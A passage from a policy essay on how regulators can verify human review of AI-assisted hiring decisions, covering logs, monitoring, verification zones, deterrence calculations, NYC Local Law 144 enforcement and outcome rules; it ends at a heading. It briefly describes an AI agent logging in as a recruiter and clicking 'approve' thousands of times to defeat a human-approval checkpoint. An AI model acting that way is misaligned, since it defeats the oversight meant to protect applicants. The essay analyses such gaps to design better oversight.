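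The AI Act's logging duties have the same gap. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, whereas no provider controls the log when someone runs an AI agent on their own computer. If the recruiter uses an ordinary chatbot, the provider has a record of the conversation, but the employer may not know the account exists.

Exam invigilators deal with the same problem by collecting phones and watching the candidates for three hours. Keeping three recruiters under such conditions for 160 hours a month would be intolerable, and impossible if they work from home. But an employer could have them judge 100 applications a month this way and compare the results with their usual work. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though people may also work differently when someone is watching.

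### What chatbot providers can see

The provider of the recruiter's chatbot has the evidence the employer lacks, unless the model runs on her own device. Some providers publish studies of how people use their systems. To protect privacy, an AI system summarises the conversations, groups similar ones and removes identifying details. Researchers then study the groups.

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used this method on more than four million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and matched them to a US government list of occupational tasks. In 57 per cent of the use they studied, people seemed to be working with the AI, for example by learning from it or improving a draft together. In the other 43 per cent, they seemed to hand over the task with little involvement.

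These categories resemble decision support and decision replacement, but they describe the conversation, not what happened afterwards. Someone who asks Claude to "choose the best two of these ten CVs" appears to be handing over the task, though she may then read all ten and choose two others. Another user may discuss the candidates with Claude for half an hour, which looks like working together, and then follow its advice on all of them. The user might also be a student on a personnel course, or an applicant who wants to know how her own CV compares.

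A regulator could still use such studies to see whether requests to rank applicants were becoming more common, and in which countries, without surveying employers. The studies could not identify which employer the requests came from, because the method removes that information to protect users. Providers are also reporting on their own customers, and each study covers only one provider. An investigator with legal authority could demand the records of a particular account, but would first need to know whose account to ask for.

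### The privacy cost of watching recruiters

The employer could try to close the gap by monitoring its recruiters with software that records their screens and keystrokes, filters that block chatbots, or cameras that would catch someone using a phone. Each of these would also collect a lot of information unrelated to AI, such as a message to a doctor or a conversation about joining a union. Screen recordings would also create extra copies of applicants' personal data.

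Monitoring can also harm the people it covers. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of workers in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found that monitoring increased stress, and they found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was less invasive and the organisation was open about it. The analysis was about performance, so it does not show whether monitoring deters people from using AI in secret.

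The law limits such monitoring too. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. The Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so an employer that used AI to check whether its recruiters were using AI could have a second high-risk system to document. *Engaged AI Governance* warns that even identifying individual overseers in the log, to record who approved what, could conflict with data privacy.

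Logs of recruiters' actions are easier to justify than screen recordings because they intrude less and provide more evidence. A log of when a recruiter opened a file and which button she pressed reveals little about her private life, but it is enough to expose two-second approvals. The employer could replace names with codes and let the inspector identify someone only if the pattern looked suspicious. Screen recordings also take much longer to inspect. Three recruiters produce 480 hours of them a month, so checking one hour in twenty would take an inspector 24 hours. A recruiter who knows about the recording can also avoid it by typing her question to an AI on her phone.

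### Verification zones

An inspector can sometimes verify a rule without knowing everything a computer system contains. To verify that a military drone cannot use force without a human decision, Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only whether AI can control a designated function, such as firing a weapon. Otherwise, inspectors would seem to need access to all of the drone's software, because an AI program could be hidden anywhere in it, and no military would allow that.

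The parts of the system that carry out the function form a "verification zone", which is open to inspectors. The rest can stay secret in "quarantine zones", which the inspectors assume contain AI. They then trace where the verification zone's instructions can come from. AI might be able to fire the weapon if it accepts commands from a quarantine zone, but not if it accepts them only from a transparent source that leads back to a person. A small piece of software at the boundary, called a checkpoint, can block unauthorised instructions.

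The method works well for case E, in which an AI system rejects applicants automatically. The designated function is sending a rejection, so the inspector can ignore the ranking model and examine only the part of the software that sends letters. If that part accepts instructions from the model, the system can reject people by itself. An inspector using this method would also find the problem in version 10 of the recruitment software, which sends rejections after 24 hours unless a recruiter objects, because a timer gives the instruction instead of a person.

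The inspector can hash the checkpoint after examining it and compare the hash at the next visit. Since a checkpoint is small and has one job, the provider should rarely need to change it. A different hash would therefore be more concerning for the checkpoint than for the whole program. If many employers use the same software, one inspection could serve all of them, as long as attestations confirm that each runs the inspected version.

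However, a checkpoint can't confirm that a human is using the account. An AI agent that can operate a web browser could log in as a recruiter and click "approve" 9,000 times. The employer could require the recruiter to touch a physical security key for each approval, which would show that someone was present, but not that they were reading what they approved.

In case D, the same inspection finds that only a recruiter can send a rejection, so the employer passes. Mittelsteadt's own design allows a similar arrangement in a drone, where a checkpoint could accept target coordinates from an AI system but block the system's commands to fire. A person would then make every decision to fire, even if she accepted every target the AI chose. In both cases, the method can verify that a person gives the command, but it can't determine what persuaded them.

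The inspection works better on advice if the inspector designates a different function. In case C, where the AI ranks the applicants, the function could be the order in which the software lists them. The inspector would find that the AI controls this order and therefore has a large influence on which 1,920 applications the recruiters read. In case D, the function could be the display of the AI's recommendation. If the employer claims that recruiters record their own judgement first, the inspector can verify that the software never shows the recommendation before they do so. Neither inspection covers AI that recruiters might use on their phones.

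Mittelsteadt warns that existing systems may be too interconnected to divide into zones, and that opening parts of them creates security risks. Recruitment software is politically easier to inspect than drones, because it contains no military secrets and a government can order an employer to admit inspectors.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips as a quick first check, though he notes that ordinary processors can run some AI programs. The check would be useless in an office, because a recruiter's computer needs no AI chip to send a CV to a chatbot in a data centre, and many new laptops contain one whether or not anybody uses it.

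### Why data-centre methods miss the recruiter

Recent studies of international agreements are fairly optimistic about verifying rules on data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that all parties trust to check the results without exposing secrets. The study deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid technical progress and AI use by militaries and intelligence agencies, which makes its optimism more persuasive.

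According to the same study, rules on mobile devices that contain AI, particularly weapons, are much harder to verify. It rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and projects that it would still be only "limited" after five years of effort. States would have to reveal how their weapons work to the rivals those weapons are meant to deter, and because the devices can move, inspectors would find them harder to locate than a data centre.

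Baker and colleagues group their verification methods into six layers, ranging from security features in chips to staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. But many of the devices they propose are not ready to use, and neither are the vast majority of the approaches that Scher and Thiergart studied.

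These methods are mostly designed to exclude small-scale use. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of chips partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres with few AI chips, though they worry that a state could combine several small centres for a secret training run. A recruiter's use of a chatbot is far below any such threshold.

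Using a chatbot to rank job applicants would go unnoticed in a large data centre's records of chip use. Suppose the centre has 10,000 chips and a verifier can explain 99 per cent of their time. In a 30-day month, that leaves 72,000 chip-hours unexplained. If the chatbot uses eight chips for ten seconds on each CV, ranking 10,000 applicants takes about 222 chip-hours, less than a three-hundredth of the unexplained time. A forbidden training run that needed millions of chip-hours would exceed the unexplained time many times over.

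Even perfect records of a data centre's use would not reveal the violation, because ranking CVs is permitted and the violation happens later, when the employer rejects someone on the basis of the ranking alone. Scher and Thiergart note that many policy goals depend on monitoring all copies of a deployed model, which is difficult because the verifier must know about every copy. They suggest keeping the model inside a secure data centre and monitoring that closely. A provider could do this with its own chatbot, but not with a model that anyone can download. A recruiter can already run a small downloaded model on her private phone, and an inspector would have to search the phone to find it.

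## How much inspection does it take to deter violations?

A regulator cannot search every recruiter's phone, but it may not have to, because most employers will follow a rule without an inspection if they expect a violation to cost them more than it saves.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In its simplest form, an employer that cares only about money follows a rule if:

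**Chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation**

If breaking the rule saves $20,000 and the fine is $100,000, the chance of detection must exceed 20 per cent to make the violation unprofitable. Doubling the fine halves the chance required, but higher fines may be a poor substitute for inspectors, even if they are cheaper. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

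Detection requires an inspector to examine the employer and then to recognise the violation, so:

**Chance of detection = chance of inspection × chance of recognition**

Police with radar guns can almost ignore the last term, because they recognise nearly every speeding car they check. An inspector who visits the employer in case D, where recruiters approve rejections with a click, will find a person's name beside every rejection and may conclude that the employer is following the rule. If she inspects half of all violators but recognises only one violation in ten, a violator's chance of detection is 5 per cent.

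### What auditors found in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring tools, provides rare evidence on how well reviewers recognize violations, because two sets of reviewers checked the same companies. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

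Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Much of this was visible in documents the companies had published. Establishing whether a recruiter had really made a decision would have been harder, so the city might have done even worse at that.

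DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations. Its commissioner at the time had already told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

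The choice of companies was also a problem, because all 32 had published bias audits. The department took their names from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not detect an employer that should have published an audit but had not, which is the main worry under null compliance. An employer that ignored the law was less likely to be caught by this review than one that published a flawed audit.

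The city accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and examine system documents, which should help inspectors recognise violations. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to research why so few people complained, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had found. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But if the department recognises few violations, it will see little evidence of them even if they are common.

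Under the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the department has a larger budget, more staff and better technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the law firm says algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

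More staff should make inspections more likely, but there is little evidence yet on whether the city recognises more of the violations it encounters. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still treated stricter compliance as conditional on the department carrying out the auditors' recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

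### From detection to inspections

Suppose an employer breaks Local Law 144 and saves an invented $20,000 a year on the bias audit, notices to applicants and staff time. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The chance of detection must then exceed 20,000 divided by 547,500, or about 3.7 per cent, to deter the employer.

If inspectors recognised every violation, the city would have to inspect only 3.7 per cent of violators to deter them. If inspectors recognise one in 17 (5.9 per cent), it must inspect about 62 per cent. Because the city doesn't know in advance who the violators are, in practice it would have to inspect about 62 per cent of all employers that might be covered.

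The ratio of one to 17 is only a rough guide to how often the city recognises a violation. The 17 were potential problems that nobody had proved to be violations, and several could have been at the same company. If only nine were real and the city's one was among them, it recognised one in nine and would have to inspect 33 per cent. The IT supplier's blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* describes the 17 as problems that the city had missed. If so, the city recognised one in 18 and would have to inspect 66 per cent.

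The fine is uncertain too. According to the same post, it is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city could choose a fine at the lower end, or fail to prove how long the employer had used the tool. The table keeps the gain at $20,000 and shows the effect of changing the penalty.

| Fine the employer expects if caught | Chance of detection needed | Share to inspect if inspectors recognise 1 violation in 17 | Share to inspect if they recognise half |
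|---|---|---|---|
| $547,500 ($1,500 a day for a year) | 3.7% | 62% | 7.3% |
| $182,500 ($500 a day for a year) | 11% | Impossible | 22% |
| $45,000 ($1,500 a day for 30 days) | 44% | Impossible | 89% |
| $500 (a single first violation) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that inspecting every employer would not be enough to deter violations. At $500 a day, for example, an employer certain to be inspected would have only a 5.9 per cent chance of being caught, but deterrence would require an 11 per cent chance.

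The calculation also assumes that the city fines every violator it recognises. Timko and Schmidt report that enforcement actions were rare and that the department did not follow up to make sure companies had fixed the problems. If the city fined only half the violators it recognised, even the maximum fine would not deter the employer at the one-in-17 rate.

Employers with the worst tools are the hardest to deter, because they can gain much more than $20,000 by hiding a bad audit. If publishing the audit would add a 5 per cent risk of losing $2 million in a discrimination lawsuit, hiding it is worth another $100,000, and the chance of detection must be 22 per cent to deter the employer, even at the maximum fine.

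Recognising more of the violations at each inspected employer can deter more than inspecting more employers. Suppose 100 employers are breaking the law and the city has 500 hours for inspections. It could spend ten hours on each of 50 employers and recognise one violation in 17, which gives each violator a 2.9 per cent chance of detection. Or it could spend 50 hours on each of ten employers, interviewing the recruiters and watching the software in use. If this let it recognise half the violations at those employers, the chance would be 5 per cent. With the maximum fine, only the second plan would deter an employer that stood to gain $20,000 from breaking the law.

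Some employers would comply with less inspection than this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that people and companies obey prohibitions for a range of reasons, including the expected consequences of detection. Employers also act on the risk they believe they face, which may differ from the actual risk. They learned from the comptroller's audit how little the city had been finding, but law firms used the same audit to warn clients that enforcement was about to become stricter.

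### What a random sample can show

Once an inspector is at an employer's office, she doesn't need to read all 10,000 applications. If 5 per cent of them involve a violation, a file picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that 59 files are all clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. By drawing 59 files, she therefore has a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one violation. At ten minutes a file, this takes about ten hours. In general, if *v* is the share of files with a violation and *n* is the number she draws:

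**Chance of meeting at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ**

The size of the company hardly matters, since 59 files are enough whether it has 10,000 applications or a million. She needs a larger sample if violations are rarer, such as 299 files if only 1 per cent involve a violation. She must also draw the files herself from a complete list, because an employer that picks them can leave out those with violations.

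The method works well when an inspector can easily see the violation in the files. In case C, where an AI system ranks the applicants, recruitment software may record that nobody opened an application before the rejection went out. Checking 59 files would then quickly expose an employer that claimed its recruiters read every application.

It works badly when she can look straight at a violation without recognising it. If *r* is her chance of recognising one, the formula becomes:

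**Chance of recognising at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *v·r*)ⁿ**

If she recognised only one violation in 17, the rate from New York, 59 files would give her just a 16 per cent chance of recognising any, and she would need more than 1,000 to reach 95 per cent. If she recognised every violation, finding none in 59 files would be good evidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the applications involved one, but at the New York rate the true share could be as high as 85 per cent.

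Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of detecting each violation, so she will eventually catch one if she reads enough files. But if a recruiter secretly takes her verdicts from a chatbot on her phone, an inspector could read all 10,000 files and have no chance of recognising this.

### Relying on complaints

Inspectors could instead wait for someone to report a problem. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. Congress can examine a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, which the paper calls "police patrols". It can also set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in when they do, which the paper calls "fire alarms".

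They argued that Congress has good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Much of the time spent on patrols goes to harmless conduct, and patrols may miss harmful conduct because they examine only a sample. Complaints direct attention to matters people care about, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding the problem.

This argument depends on victims noticing the harm and knowing whom to tell. A tenant without heating knows that something is wrong, but a rejected job applicant usually has only a letter that any of the employers in cases B to E could have sent. A rejection that arrives at three in the morning, four minutes after she applied, might make her suspicious, but an employer can avoid this by holding its letters until working hours.

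Complaints are an especially poor way to enforce Local Law 144. An applicant who never receives the required notice has little reason to think the law applies to her, so an employer that fails to send it also removes the main thing that might prompt her to complain.

The city nevertheless relied mainly on complaints, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city received two in two years. The state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, which routed only three correctly. In one case, Timko and Schmidt write, the operator told the caller to submit the complaint to the employer she was complaining about.

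Bad routing cannot be the main reason for so few complaints, however. If the helpline passes on a quarter of complaints, the two received suggest that people made about eight. Twelve calls are too few to measure the rate precisely, but even if the helpline passed on only one complaint in 20, the total would be about 40 in a city with millions of workers. Most people who might have had grounds to complain probably never tried. The city has promised to fix the routing but declined to research why so few people complain, which seems to be the larger problem.

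A council bill from May 2026 would set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight within the department, with an online complaint portal and public outreach, according to Hoodline (2026). The portal would help people who already suspect a violation. Outreach might lead more people to suspect one, but an applicant who knows the law still can't see how an employer ranked her.

Complaints and inspections work best together. An inspector can learn from a complaint which employer to visit and what to look for, while random inspections reach employers whose applicants don't know that anything went wrong. The auditors also suggested that the city look for leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which sometimes name the suppliers or users of hiring tools, and check whether those companies comply with Local Law 144.

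### Whistleblowers and other insiders

A recruiter knows things that applicants and inspectors can't easily find out, such as whether anyone reads the lowest-ranked applications. In a catalogue of 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research, Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. The catalogue is meant for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which his employer, the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours. Many of the mechanisms, such as monitoring chip factories, would be useless in a recruitment office. Those that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, carry over better because recruitment offices also have employees.

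Scher suggests offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, protection against retaliation, and payment. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive about $55,000 to $164,000 from a fine of $547,500, which is probably enough to interest a recruiter, but only $50 to $150 from a fine of $500. The federal programme pays only if the penalties exceed $1 million, so a city that copied it would need a much lower threshold.

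Even a small chance that each employee will report a violation can add a lot to deterrence. Suppose each of the three recruiters has a 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is then 5.9 per cent, which is above the 3.7 per cent needed at the maximum fine, as long as the regulator confirms every report and acts on it. With 100 employees who know about the violation, the chance would be 87 per cent. A report also helps the inspector recognise what she finds, because she arrives knowing which records to request and whom to interview.

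The recruiters' chances of reporting are unlikely to be independent, though. All three may fear the same manager, and in a team of three the employer can easily guess who made an anonymous report. Recruiters may also not want to report violations they took part in, such as approving thousands of rejections without reading the files. If one recruiter uses a chatbot in secret, her colleagues may not know about it. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful against a company policy than against one person's private habit.

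Several other mechanisms in the catalogue could be adapted to hiring:

- **Signed statements from several employees.** Scher proposes that at least five people from different divisions regularly declare that no forbidden research is under way. This is cheap, but he thinks it would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. In hiring, a recruiter, an IT manager and a lawyer could each sign, so that the employer would have to involve all three in a lie.
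- **Advance registration.** An organisation declares its plans before it starts. If a violation comes to light later, either the authority misclassified the plan or the organisation evaded the procedure, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. An employer could register how it intended to use a ranking before switching it on.
- **Inspections at short notice.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in any member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. No state has ever invoked this right. Short notice would stop an employer from hiding its records, but would not recover a judgement that nobody recorded.
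- **Resident inspectors.** The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who sat with three recruiters all month would learn a great deal, but at a cost out of proportion to the risk.

Scher ranks the mechanisms by informally judging their costs and benefits, and has not tested them. He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects, while automated checks would suit organisations that have declared themselves. He warns that governments could misuse some mechanisms for surveillance or political repression, but considers whistleblowing one of the least invasive.

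### Rewarding what inspectors can count

Inspectors who cannot observe careful judgement may instead reward something they can count, such as overrides. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can make the work worse. In its model, a worker divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A stronger reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others. For instance, teachers paid according to test results may teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

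Suppose the employer pays its recruiters $5 for each override. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a recruiter who reads carefully will find one error in every 20 files. At two and a half minutes a file, each correction takes her 50 minutes, even if she never misses an error. She could earn the same $5 in two seconds by changing a recommendation at random, but 19 out of 20 such changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An inspector who treats a low override rate as suspicious can create a similar incentive without paying anyone.

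Holmström and Milgrom propose weakening the reward for the measurable task when the unmeasured one matters, sometimes to the point of paying a fixed wage. Employers can also divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Under the first approach, the recruiters would get a fixed salary and have no target for overrides. The inspector could still use the override rate to choose which files to examine, as long as the recruiters gained nothing by changing it. Paying recruiters for the planted errors they catch in seeded cases would reward something closer to careful work, but it would also give them a reason to look for the invented applicants and hurry through the real ones.

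Regulators respond to incentives too. If the city council judged the department by the number of companies it reviewed, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to skim more published bias audits. Counting the violations found would encourage the department to review more thoroughly, but also to favor trivial violations that are easy to prove. The state auditors used a better test. They reviewed the same 32 companies again, which showed how much the department had missed. Repeating the exercise today would show whether the new staff and budget have helped the department find more than the one problem in 17 it found then.

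## Which rules work without observing every decision?

If inspectors recognise one violation in 17, New York City would have to inspect most employers to deter violations, even at the maximum fine. Lawmakers can make inspection easier by basing rules on facts that leave better evidence than whether a recruiter paid attention. They can limit errors and disparities in hiring, or require employers to prove that people reviewed the applications. They can also regulate AI use whether or not a person approves the result, ban AI from some decisions, or set conditions on the purchase of AI systems and give applicants a remedy afterwards.

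### Testing the results

An outcome rule limits how many errors a hiring process may make, or how unequally it may treat groups of applicants, however people and software divide the work. American discrimination law already contains such a rule. According to JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026*, employers can be liable if their selection software disproportionately excludes a protected group and they cannot show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An inspector can apply an outcome rule by checking who applied and whom the employer invited to interview, without observing how recruiters made each decision.

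Even these data can be hard to get, as the audits published under Local Law 144 show. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but many of the audits were poor evidence about the employers that published them.

The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. When there are too few real applicants, auditors may use test data, and some auditors used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores. For tools that score people, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In case C, where an AI system ranks the applicants, the top 5,000 are above the median, but the recruiters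 read only the top 1,920. Equal shares of men and women could therefore score above the median while the recruiters read mostly men's applications.

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that 4,500 men, 4,500 women and 1,000 people who do not state their sex apply to the employer in case C. The recruiters read the applications of 900 men, 820 women and 200 of the others. The impact ratio for women is their rate of 18.2 per cent divided by the men's rate of 20 per cent, or 0.91. But if those 200 were all men and the 800 others whose applications were not read were all women, the true ratio would be 0.66.

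Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. They found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone missing belonged to a single group, and 28 per cent if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

A better test would use the employer's own applicants and its final invitations. It would then cover the recruiters' choices as well as the software's, which matters because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed the AI's racial preferences. Employers could run such a test often. The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to review those decisions for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*.

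An outcome rule can also limit errors. In case D, where recruiters approve rejections with a click, an outside recruiter could read 400 of the rejected applications in full and count how many the employer rejected for lacking a qualification the applicant had. At fifteen minutes each, this would take 100 hours. If she found eight such errors, she would estimate the error rate at about 2 per cent, and plausibly between 1 and 4 per cent. She could do the same in case E, where no recruiter is involved.

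Good results under an outcome rule do not show that people remain in charge, because an employer in case E could pass every test. Whether this weakness matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want human review because it protects applicants from mistakes and discrimination, they can test for those directly, and an employer whose recruiters catch errors will do better on those tests. An outcome test measures the wrong thing if lawmakers want people to keep their influence over who gets a job, which is closer to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

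### Making the employer prove review

An inspector who suspects that nobody read an application normally has to prove it. Under a reversed burden of proof, the decision counts as automated unless the employer's records show that a person reviewed it. The inspector can then rely on missing records, which are much easier to detect than a reviewer's inattention.

Colorado's presumption of influence is one version, and the ICO has suggested another. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Many employers would struggle to meet this standard. Those the ICO spoke to for its 2026 recruitment report could not consistently show how they had kept managers from relying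 too heavily on scores when many people applied.

Suppose the employer in case D rejects 9,000 applicants a month and has good evidence of review for 1,500. The other 7,500 rejections count as automated. Under the invented rule against rejection by AI alone, the employer would have committed 7,500 violations and would have a strong reason to fabricate records. Under current British law, it would mostly have to inform those applicants and offer them human intervention. If 2 per cent asked for it and each review took fifteen minutes, the reviews would take 37.5 hours a month, compared with 1,250 hours for spending ten minutes on each of the 7,500 files. Reversing the burden of proof therefore works better when an automated decision brings extra duties than when it is forbidden, because an honest employer has an easier option than faking records.

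Some employers would still only pretend to review the rejections. A chatbot could write a plausible reason for each of the 9,000 rejections overnight, and the recruiters could sign them all without reading one. A law that accepted written reasons as proof of review would create a lot of paperwork but might not lead to any more review.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by specifying which records count. Total payroll hours are hard to fake, and judgements recorded before the software shows its recommendation are at least independent of it. The best evidence would be how often recruiters catch planted test cases written by an outside body, because this measures whether the review works, not whether someone documented it. But a catch rate describes a recruiter's work in general and cannot prove that she read a particular nurse's CV. The ICO applies its draft criteria to every decision, so a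 regulator that relied on catch rates would be accepting weaker proof.

### Covering advice as well as decisions

Lawmakers can also make the line between support and replacement matter less by covering both. Canada's directive covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so an inspector only has to show that the output reached the person deciding. When New York City was drafting the rules for Local Law 144, the research institute Data & Society argued that the law should cover any algorithmic scoring in hiring. According to its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, people still make the final decision in most commercial systems, after software has scored and sorted the applicants. A law limited to tools that replace human judgement, or nearly do, would leave most of those applicants unprotected.

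Under this design, the duties depend on how much the decision affects people. The spell-checker in case A would carry no duties, or at most an entry in a register. Summaries, rankings, recommendations and automatic rejections all help determine who gets a job, so cases B to E would carry the same duties, such as telling applicants and testing the outcomes. The employer would gain nothing by adding a button that turns case E into case D. Impact is also easier to observe than weight, because an inspector can tell that a decision is about a job without knowing who or what made it.

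The main complaint about broad coverage is the burden of complying. In March 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill covering AI systems intended to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. Cooley's *How employers should reshape AI use as laws evolve* (2025) reports that he thought it would place an "especially onerous burden" on smaller employers. Newsom objected to covering innocuous tools for a similar reason.

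Reliable cost figures are scarce. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that reading the new guidance would cost each organisation £111, based on a manager taking 3 hours and 10 minutes to read 14,184 words at £35 an hour. The ICO estimates that 44,000 British businesses use automated decision-making, so one reading at each would cost about £4.9 million. If a broader law applied to ten times as many businesses, reading guidance of the same length would cost them about £49 million.

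The ICO calls the £111 a lower bound, since several teams at a large organisation may have to read the guidance. It lists other costs without estimating them, including checks on suppliers, fairness tests, record-keeping and replies to applicants. It attributes most of these to the law rather than to its guidance.

The figure of 44,000 businesses may also be too low. It comes from a survey in which 1 per cent of businesses reported automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that so few did because many systems keep some human involvement, but its recruitment report showed that employers can be wrong about that involvement. Some of the cost of a broader law would therefore fall on employers that don't realise the present law already covers them.

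Checking costs much less per application for a large employer than for a small one. At the ICO's £35 an hour, the 100-hour test of rejected applications would cost £3,500. For the employer with 10,000 applications a month, running it once a year would cost about 3 pence per application. A firm with 50 applications a year that had every one reread would pay £8.75 for each, about 300 times as much, and would still have too few rejections for a useful test. This supports Youngkin's point about small employers, but it is a reason to exempt them from the expensive duties, or let them rely on their supplier's tests, not to leave the large employer's ranking tool out of the law.

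Grading does not remove every dispute about scope. Someone must still decide, for example, which duties apply to interview-scheduling software that offers some applicants a slot next week and others one next month. Such disputes should be rarer than those over whether a recruiter really made the decision.

### Keeping some decisions free of AI

Universities face a similar problem with essays, and some have stopped trying to control AI in most of a student's work. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, a guide commissioned by Australia's higher education regulator, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use in assessments with certainty. They also warn that allowing any AI use in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task, because nobody can enforce a partial limit. The three alternatives they see are permitting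 AI within set limits, designing tasks in which its use does not matter, and supervising students directly.

Several universities now divide assessments into two groups. According to the University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education*, students complete "secure" assessments in person and under supervision, sometimes with AI, while the university encourages them to use AI responsibly in "open" assessments. The University of New England in Australia planned a similar division from the start of 2026. UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA* states that it will not be possible to prohibit or restrict generative AI in unsupervised tasks. Both universities have replaced a rule about AI use they could not observe with a procedure that an invigilator can watch.

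Lodge and colleagues note that a secure task in every subject gives quick and visible assurance, but adds scheduling and supervision work and may lead universities to rely too much on exams. Securing a few important points across a whole degree requires fewer supervised tasks but much more coordination between teachers. Lodge and colleagues base their advice more on expert judgement and the universities' own plans than on measured results. Atif, Jha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Institutional alignment with TEQSA's generative AI principles in Australian universities* that few studies have examined how universities' responses match the regulator's standards.

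The employer could reserve its interviews in the same way. A recruiter would meet each of the 200 invited applicants in person for 45 minutes, without a screen, and record her verdict before leaving the room. This would take 150 hours a month, and an observer could verify that no AI took part. The recruiter would also have to prepare from the original CVs, because she might otherwise remember an AI summary she had read the day before.

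The procedure would not help the other 9,800 applicants. A few supervised exams can support a judgement about a student's whole degree because the same student takes all of them, but in hiring, interviewing one applicant doesn't show whether anyone read another's CV. Even a ten-minute conversation with each of the 10,000 applicants would take 1,667 hours, about four times what the three recruiters have.

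Reserved procedures therefore suit decisions that are few and serious. An employer may dismiss only a handful of people a year, so it could hold an hour's hearing for each, where a manager listens to the employee and reads the personnel file without AI. Once SB 947, the law on dismissals that Newsom signed in 2026, takes effect in 2027, California's labor commissioner could also check whether these hearings took place. The employer could let the rejected applicants request a reading of their applications without AI, which would take little time if few people asked.

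### Conditions on purchase

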